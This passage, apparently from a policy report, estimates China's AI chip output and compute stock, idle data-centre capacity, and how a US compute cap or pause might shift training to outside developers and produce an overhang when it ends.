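Most of these figures come from Epoch AI. The last two rows are estimates from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), which modelled the GB300, a system that combines B300s with Nvidia's own CPUs. Huawei does much better in inference than in training because inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

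In the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind, and expects Nvidia's advantage in peak speed per chip to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to approach the speed of Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. Huawei may release the 970 slightly earlier, since it said in September that the preceding chip was three quarters ahead of schedule and would be ready in early 2027 (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026).

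### How much compute China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. Those chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Epoch puts shipments of Google's chips, which Google develops with Broadcom, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, more than twice what it expects Huawei to make all year.

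Other Chinese companies add a little. Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026. If these are about as fast as its earlier ones, they amount to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring the two companies' combined output to about a million.

Much of this output contains foreign parts. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, they found logic made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the December 2024 ban, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's Ascends contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half the total, 750,000 chips, probably use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity, and Huawei sells them mainly for one stage of inference.

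With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Chinese memory factories are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to still have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times, so Huawei's slower logic will also increasingly hold it back.

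These estimates are uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI once cited 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Ascend shipments at 507,000, most of them 910Bs. But even an error that large would leave Huawei with about a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026.

### How much compute China has

China has far more compute than its factories could have supplied. ChinaTalk counted chips from every source, roughly to the end of 2025, and estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world's total. A colleague independently got nearly the same number by working backwards from the needs of Chinese models.

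| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese-made chips supply about a third of China's compute, and American companies' chips supply nearly all the rest. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to still provide about two-thirds at the end of 2027. After four years of controls, Chinese developers have mostly found other ways to use American chips and only partly replaced them.

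The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 160,000 arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Criminal cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the chips, and the estimate depends mainly on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected. Trade records are further evidence that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

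Rented chips are the largest source and the least certain. Most are in Southeast Asia, and many are newer and faster than anything China can legally import. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres there, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes. So distance evidently doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, despite ChinaTalk's doubts.

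For most of this period, renting was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to change that, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill by May. The November 2026 restrictions extend to some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

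Chinese data centres are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

News reports often say that a model "uses" Huawei chips, which can refer to pre-training, post-training or inference (running the finished model for customers). Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text, usually takes the most computation in a single run. Post-training then refines the model. Much of it consists of having the model write answers and grading them, so it resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does.

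DeepSeek's early success owed little to Chinese chips. It trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s and built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on top of V3. The H800 was nearly as fast as the H100 but had slower links between chips, so DeepSeek had overcome slow links, not a lack of fast chips. DeepSeek gave a training cost of about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. However, Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

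The clearest recorded failure to replace Nvidia's chips came when DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, previewed in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and runs it on them. Reuters reported that DeepSeek also used Ascends for some of the training, but did not establish which stage. Liang told investors in July that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current ones. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Those reports and the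 Reuters report could both be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Huawei chips afterwards.

Engineers have since shown that they can post-train V4 on Huawei hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a system that does this for the whole V4 family, adjusting all of each model's weights. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) also reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with the far more complex process of training.

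The best evidence that a model can be trained entirely on Chinese chips is Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 35 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the product of these last two numbers, which gives about 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar and the final run took about 33 days. Nobody outside the company has verified its account, but the numbers are consistent with each other.

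LongCat-2.0 is a real achievement, but it isn't a frontier model. Grok 4, from 2025, took about 50 times as much compute, and outside tests place LongCat-2.0 near the smaller models that American companies sell cheaply. Other Chinese developers have trained models on domestic chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five in June and reported that more laboratories were trying such chips for earlier phases of training. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, adds one that China Telecom trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, a much smaller cluster than Meituan's.

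| Model | Trained on Chinese chips? | Runs on Chinese chips? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | No | Yes, after conversion |
| DeepSeek R2 | Attempted, without success | |
| DeepSeek V4 | Partly; no proof for pre-training | Yes |
| LongCat-2.0 | Yes, according to Meituan | |
| MiniMax M4 | Not established | Yes |

MiniMax's M4, released in December 2026, shows how much further Chinese chips have come in running models than in training them. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reports that M4 produces about 1,600 tokens a second on each Ascend 950DT chip, as many as some smaller models produce on Nvidia's GB300. But MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

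As of early December 2026, there is no good evidence that anyone has trained a frontier-scale model wholly on Chinese hardware. Cunningham thinks this is becoming possible for models that need relatively little compute. He estimates that Kimi K3, the model that impressed Washington in July, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat that run in about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 days depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of GB300s would need about five days.

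The final training run might use a fifth or less of the compute such a project needs, so the developer would want 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips for much of a year. That is between a sixth and a third of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### The cost of using worse chips

In 2024, Paul Scharre of CNAS forecast that developers who had to rely on older chips would face a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027.

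The extra cost of using Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's was small at first. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the Ascend 910B was about a third as fast as the H100 and cost about a third as much, so the two were equally cost-effective on paper, although weak software put the 910B at a disadvantage. In 2026, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. The gap is wider in actual training, where one GB300 does the work of eight to ten 950DTs. Those would cost $160,000 to $200,000, compared with about $40,000 for a B300, so the Huawei chips alone cost four to five times as much for the same work.

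If Nvidia's advantage per chip reaches 17.5-fold in 2027 and its chips still cost twice as much as Huawei's, the penalty will be about ninefold in theory and higher in practice. Scharre's forecast would then be about right. But Nvidia may charge more for its new chips, and some of the systems in that comparison have reportedly been delayed until 2028.

The forecast describes Chinese developers' actual costs less well, because they don't have to rely on old chips. Huawei keeps improving its chips, and developers can rent Nvidia's latest ones abroad. A company that trains on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia avoids the penalty of using Chinese chips altogether.

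The extra cost of using worse chips also matters less over time to a developer willing to trail the leader. Egan cites research showing that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose compute costs five times as much as the leader's could match the leader's present capability at the leader's original cost after about 19 months, or after about 27 months if its compute costs ten times as much. If the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, even the tenfold penalty would be offset in about nine months. Waiting for these gains could let a developer catch up with a leader that has paused, but not overtake one that keeps advancing.

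### Did the controls hold China back or create a rival?

Anthropic argues that the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese companies stay close only through talent, loopholes and copying American models. Anthropic clearly benefits from the controls because they hurt its competitors, but several people with the opposite interest agree that chips are in short supply. Liang and Yan both complained of a lack of chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

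The other reading is that American restrictions gave China's chip industry the customers it had lacked. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese chips took 41%, Chan (2026) told a House committee. Nvidia's chief executive has since said its share has fallen to zero, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). These customers also help Huawei improve its software by finding faults that appear only in large-scale use.

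Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and Chan mentions a national plan from 2014. But he says the controls from Trump's first term and from 2022 and 2023 made self-sufficiency a much higher priority for Chinese policymakers. Chinese chipmakers now aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two.

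Beijing has avoided the H200, which is some of the best evidence for the second reading. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concludes from this that American companies will no longer dominate the Chinese market. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would add computing power equal to more than a quarter of Huawei's whole output for 2026. A government that cared only about training the best model this year would have taken them, but Beijing apparently preferred to protect orders for its own chipmakers.

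The decision also makes it harder to judge how well the controls work. Since early 2026, some of China's shortage has been Beijing's choice, so American policy isn't responsible for all of it. The choice was also less harmful to China than it looks. Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad, and 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just below the export limits.

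The shortage already exists, but the rival industry will remain small for years. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Chinese chips could therefore matter a great deal during a ten-year pause, but a one-year pause would end before most of the new factories made much difference.

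### From a restricted follower to a restricted leader

Export controls restrict the follower while the leader keeps training. A cap on American training would instead restrict the leader, so China's record under export controls is an imperfect guide to the effects of a cap.

For four years Chinese developers have had poor chips but a steady supply of new American models and methods to learn from. If American developers were capped, Chinese developers would have the same chips but less to copy, so their recent pace probably overstates how fast they would advance.

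On the other hand, a cap could make good chips easier for outsiders to get. American companies now buy almost everything that chip factories can produce. The Institute for Progress reports that some customers offer double the regular price to secure supplies, and that making chips for China leaves fewer for American buyers. If a cap reduced American demand, prices would fall and data centres abroad would have more chips to rent out. But little would change if American companies used their spare chips to serve customers instead. Export controls would have to stay in place, as Amodei wants, to keep the freed chips from going straight to China.

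Export controls pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei by taking other chips away from them. A limit on American training runs would not take chips away from them, but it would give China a different reason to invest, the chance to lead. Because a FLOP cap counts operations on any chip, American developers could not escape it by switching hardware, so substitution matters only for developers outside the cap.

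Cunningham's estimates give a rough idea of how long a Chinese company would need to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, if American companies stopped training. It would need nearly three years with 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. It would need a little over five months with all 320,000 that Huawei is likely to make in 2026, if they worked together as efficiently as the smaller cluster. It would need three and a half months with 50,000 rented GB300s. If each GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, those 50,000 chips are roughly an eighth of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies already rent, although that compute is spread over many sites.

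During a pause of a year or two, an outsider's access to American chips would therefore matter more than the quality of Huawei's chips. The restrictions of November 2026 cover part of that access, but they will be hard to enforce. Chan told NDTV in September that controlling remote use would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, particularly in Southeast Asia and Japan, and that any success would be "a matter of degrees".

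## Can idle or scattered data centres supply frontier training?

During a pause, an outsider that can't buy enough good chips might try to use other people's idle data centres. Reports from China in 2024 and 2025 described a lot of idle capacity. Whether it could support a frontier model depends on how many chips the training takes and how closely they must be linked.

### What a frontier run needs

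Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Repeating the run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s and roughly 200 megawatts of electricity. This assumes each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, which gives about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over the 100 days.

Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, but it dates from 2025. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a spring 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each took about 10^27 FLOP. The commenter also assumed that developers now train mainly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used to calculate the figure of 145,000 chips. The faster format offsets the larger run, so a run of 10^27 FLOP in the 8-bit format also needs about 145,000 chips.

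Newer runs may be larger. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs followed that trend after Grok 4, they reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 100 days, 16-bit | H100s for 100 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 72,000 |
| Mythos or Spud (2026, estimated) | 10^27 | 290,000 | 145,000 |
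| Largest run of late 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10^27 | 1.45 million | 720,000 |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Companies usually avoid very long runs because rivals release better models in the meantime, but an outsider would have less reason to hurry while the leaders were paused. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could match Grok 4's training compute in about six months at 40% of peak speed. At the 30% that engineers reached in a carefully tuned run on Huawei chips, it would need about eight months, plus any time lost to breakdowns. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take it five to seven years. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would cut these times by about two-fifths.

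### Where the reports of idle capacity come from

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese local governments, state companies and private investors rushed to build AI data centres. They proposed more than 500 projects in 2023, and at least 150 were operating by late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Some owners never meant to sell computing and used the projects to qualify for cheap land or subsidised electricity, which some sold back to the grid at a profit. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* reported in September 2024 that operators had overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work.

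People often quote three figures for the resulting surplus, but these measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese news outlets, early 2025 | Newly built computing resources, apparently in AI data centres |
| 20–30% in use | Four unnamed Reuters sources, July 2025 | Data centres backed by local governments, with no separate figure for AI chips |
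| Under 5% in use | China's State Information Centre, 2024 | Ordinary processors (CPUs) in privately held servers |

Caiwei Chen's investigation for MIT Technology Review made the 80% figure widely known. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that Chen took the number from Chinese news outlets, while her own sources, including contractors and an executive at a GPU server company, described empty buildings. The figure is an upper limit on the unused share of new capacity. It doesn't apply to all of China's AI chips, many of which belong to large technology companies that keep them in use.

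The estimate of 20–30% comes from a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025). China's industry ministry had by then licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, most of which can't have been AI centres. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 the country had 633 large data centres and only 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the Chinese term for those built for AI. Reuters mentioned both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so its figure probably covers a mixture of centres. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* then retold the story as being about surplus "CPU power", a phrase Reuters had not used.

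The lowest figure is for CPU utilisation in private companies' servers, not for AI chips. In *Tech war*, Che attributes it to a State Information Centre report on the public cloud.

The word "utilisation" is ambiguous. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes the share of chips that operators have installed, the share they have assigned to customers and the share doing productive work. Utilisation can also mean the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. By that measure, a data centre using all its chips for a training run might show only 40%, so a reading of 30% wouldn't mean that most of its chips were free.

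Even a small surplus of chips could still matter. By ChinaTalk's count, data centres in China held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a tenth had been idle, those 180,000 would have been enough on paper to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The exact share of idle chips therefore matters less than whether they could be used together to train one model.

### How much of the surplus lasted into 2026

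Rents are better evidence than utilisation figures, because the owner of an idle server has a reason to lower the rent. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from 180,000 yuan during the boom to 75,000 yuan by early 2025. Around Beijing, it was 65,000 yuan in June 2026 but had risen to 96,000 by November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). The article draws on brokers' reports that recommend companies in the rental business, so its forecasts of an ever-growing shortage deserve some caution.

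Other price reports show the same rise. In October, SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) recorded rising rents even for the A100, the chip that preceded the H100. In the remote northwest, where much of the surplus had been, one owner was asking 87,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a one-year lease. In August, contracts of four to five years in the same region had cost 75,000–76,000 yuan a month. Short leases normally cost more than long ones, so this doesn't prove a 15% rise in two months, but owners would be unlikely to charge a premium if they had many idle H100s.

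Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported in July that lower- and mid-tier chips remained underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. In November, Zheng told a conference in Shanghai that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". A Tencent executive at the same event said demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

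Some Chinese chips had also found customers. In September, one customer was willing to pay 20,000 yuan a month to rent a server with Huawei's 910B2 chips for three years, provided it was in eastern China, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* put the 2026 supply of AI chips to Chinese companies at up to 3.5 million and demand at well over 5 million.

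Most of the surplus of good chips had therefore disappeared by late 2026, leaving mainly older, weaker or badly supported ones. An outsider hoping to train a frontier model on spare Chinese capacity would have had a better chance in early 2025, when far fewer companies wanted that capacity. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reported that, by one count, only a tenth of the 144 Chinese companies that had registered language models in 2024 were still actively investing in large-scale training.

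Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that Beijing wants to keep building data centres in the remote west to absorb surplus wind and solar power. Ma also suggests that Chinese technology companies may spend less than American ones partly because they use state-backed data centres. If so, some of the data centres that seemed wasteful in 2025 are now supporting the companies most likely to gain from an American pause.

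### Why idle machines are hard to combine

Because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, even a few slow ones can hold up the rest. Suppose 1,000 chips share the work equally and ten run at half speed. The other 990 finish early and wait, so the whole cluster runs at half speed. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but only if they know each chip's speed in advance and it stays steady.

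Mixing brands makes this much harder, because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software. Che reports that hardware from several Chinese makers is difficult to configure together, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favour domestic hardware, which made the problem worse.

Distance is a separate problem because data moves more slowly between cities than within a data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it once between two cities over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 160 seconds. A single H100 server listed by SMM has network cards rated at 400 gigabits a second, and a large data centre has thousands of such servers exchanging data at once. Chips in different cities must therefore wait for each other or keep working with out-of-date information.

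Remoteness alone doesn't make a data centre unsuitable for training. China wanted its western data centres to respond within 20 milliseconds, and many failed. Such delays matter to a bank or to someone using a chatbot, but a training run has no customers waiting for answers, so a site in Inner Mongolia would work very well if it were large enough. Many of the idle sites are too small, however. Helen Fang of HSBC told the South China Morning Post that they tended to be far from the main cities or too small for mainstream demand.

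Much of the idle capacity is also idle for only part of the day. Zheng points out that operators run short of chips at peak hours and have some to spare at night, with no cheaper night rate to even out demand. A developer could use the spare hours for short experiments, but a frontier run needs its chips day and night for months.

The Chinese government planned to standardise the connections between the country's public computing centres by 2028 and sell their spare capacity through a state-run cloud service. Chen Yili, an engineer at a government think tank, said customers wouldn't need to know which chips they were using. That is realistic for inference, because a few chips can handle each request separately, but much less realistic for training a large model.

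Idle capacity could still help training indirectly, because a developer that served its customers from scattered, weaker chips could use its best cluster to train the next model. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A Chinese developer with the same split would double its compute for research and training if it could move all its customers elsewhere. That doubling is equivalent to about three months of progress at the rate the Institute for Progress uses. DeepSeek already runs its V4 model on Huawei chips, so serving customers is a more plausible use of China's surplus capacity than one large training run across dozens of half-empty data centres.

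### Training across several sites

Large companies can join a few big data centres with very fast dedicated lines. Epoch AI notes that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that developers who can't lengthen their runs further may instead spread them over more clusters. Joining data centres this way requires a handful of very large sites with the same kind of chip, so it does little to help an outsider that has only small sites with mixed chips.

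Some Chinese reports are more optimistic. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that a network linking 40 cities opened in December 2025 and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure means little without the size of the model and the number of chips involved. Zheng's complaint about regional mismatches a year later also suggests that the network could not make scattered chips work as one machine at frontier scale.

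Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Grok 4, released the following year, took about 8,000 times as much. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, internet-based runs would have to grow about 30-fold a year to close that gap in five years.

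Scher and colleagues would limit unmonitored chips as well as large data centres, partly because someone might spread a covert run over many sites.

### Where the compute would go during a pause

A pause would itself create spare capacity, much better than that in China's half-empty data centres. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put the combined compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, about 3 million of these were used for research and training. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies had at the time, including what they rented abroad.

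The amount of compute freed depends on what the rule forbids. If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, a ban on those runs alone would free about 300,000 H100-equivalents across the five companies, which the companies could use for more experiments. Only a rule that also restricted research would free anything close to 3 million.

Most of the freed chips would probably go to serving customers, and some rules would require companies to use them this way. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months. If customers' demand grew equally fast, doubling the chips available to them would amount to about half a year of normal growth. Demand was strong in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A sudden release of 3 million H100-equivalents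 would still lower prices for a while, and less constrained developers would be among the customers who benefited.

Few owners would leave good chips idle by choice. An H100 rented for about 17 yuan ($2.50) an hour around Beijing in November. Its electricity, including cooling, would cost less than 20 cents an hour at an assumed price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Chinese operators shut down whole data centres in 2025, when the rent they could get no longer covered electricity and maintenance, but rents in a pause would have to fall very far before American owners did the same.

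Companies could also rent chips freed by a cap or pause to other developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks. The deal moved compute from xAI, which had an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, to Anthropic, which had the highest grade. If Anthropic alone paused, the same rental market could move compute to developers with lower grades.

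If an American law bound every domestic developer, only foreign developers would fall outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the companies that rent it to them, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, would largely decide who used it next. Oracle has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Tencent, which is the kind of rental that the November 2026 restrictions are meant to limit. Selling the chips would be slower than renting them out, since the buyer would have to ship and reinstall them, and export controls rule out legal sales of the best ones to China.

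Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was in use for running smaller companies' language models, recommending videos and advertisements, generating images and doing scientific work. A developer outside those five could outbid some of these users, but it would be competing for chips in an expensive market.

### Whether local votes push building abroad

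On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. If companies respond by building overseas, more of the world's compute could be in places where an American cap is hard to enforce.

By late 2026, there was little sign in Asia of American developers seeking foreign sites. About 90% of recent data-centre leases in Hong Kong went to Chinese companies, an analyst said in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring* (2026). In November, after Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, one Singapore-based group complained that it was hard to find enough such clients outside the United States. American developers seeking foreign sites would have filled that gap. However, both reports reflect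 decisions companies made before the votes, and a month is too short for a vote to change where they build.

A local ban affects one county or town, so a company can usually look for another site in the same country. A national ban would give it a much stronger reason to go abroad. Representative Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, called for a national moratorium on AI data centres in June, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026).

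Putting a data centre abroad wouldn't necessarily free its American owner from an American cap, since Congress could apply the cap to American companies wherever they train. But the local government could refuse to let American inspectors in, and a foreign developer might rent the site later. Building abroad therefore increases the capacity available to developers outside the cap, even if no American company moves to escape it.

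### What happens when a pause ends

If companies keep adding chips during a pause, they can use them for much larger training runs when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written in 2023 when GPT-4 was the frontier model, measures this "overhang" by how far leading labs could quickly scale up training if the rules allowed it. A rapid jump can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the restriction.

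AI Impacts describes two extreme possibilities for a lab that stops for two years. The lab could return at once to the old trend, or it could resume from where it stopped, at the old rate, and stay two years behind that trend. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two.

At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would grow 25-fold in two years without a pause. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling during a two-year pause, it would be nine times as large by the end, and a run of the same length could then use nine times as much compute without taking a bigger share of the world's chips. To make up the rest of the 25-fold growth, a company would have to train for longer or take chips away from other uses. If researchers also kept finding more efficient methods during the pause, tripling what each operation achieves every year, the new model would benefit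 from another ninefold gain. A pause that also stopped research would remove most of that gain.

Companies might not keep buying chips at this rate, though. AI is the main use for them, and investors who saw the government stop frontier training might doubt that training would ever resume. Some researchers would leave for other fields and take time to return. Experience matters too, since a lab that has recently managed a run of 10^27 FLOP will do better at 10^28 than one that hasn't.

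History offers few clear cases of catch-up after a pause. The land speed record hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars, and the record rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend. The rapid growth of AI after 2022 is a partial parallel, because no rule had held AI back. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the speed of that growth to resources that were already in place, including factories that made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. The example still shows how fast a field can grow when the hardware it needs already exists.

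Governments can reduce the jump by ending a restriction gradually. American biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, then adopted strict guidelines the following year instead of returning to unrestricted work. A compute cap could likewise rise in steps, though that would be harder if a court struck it down or if panic in Washington over a foreign model ended it.

The number of copies of a model could jump even without a jump in the size of training runs. A reader of AI Impacts pointed out that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on about eight. If companies spent a pause filling data centres with inference chips, they could run enormous numbers of copies of the first new model on the day they finished it. The hardwired pause would also allow this, unless each chip had the weights of one approved model built in.

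AI Impacts thinks a rapid jump would be bad for safety. Time is most useful just before models become dangerous, when researchers have powerful systems to study and a clearer idea of the risks. A long halt followed by a rush through that period could waste much of the time gained.

People who oppose a pause often say both that the leader would lose its lead and that the pause would end in a dangerous jump, but the more true one of these is, the less true the other is. If American companies could quickly return to the old trend, a Chinese developer that had drawn level during the pause would soon fall behind again. If they could instead only resume progress at the old rate, there would be little danger of a jump, but they would have permanently lost the months they spent waiting.

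## Does a compute cap slow the search for cheaper training?

As training methods improve, developers can train increasingly capable models under a fixed FLOP cap. The faster the methods improve, the sooner developers can reach a given capability within the cap, and the cap itself may change how fast the methods improve.

### How fast training gets cheaper

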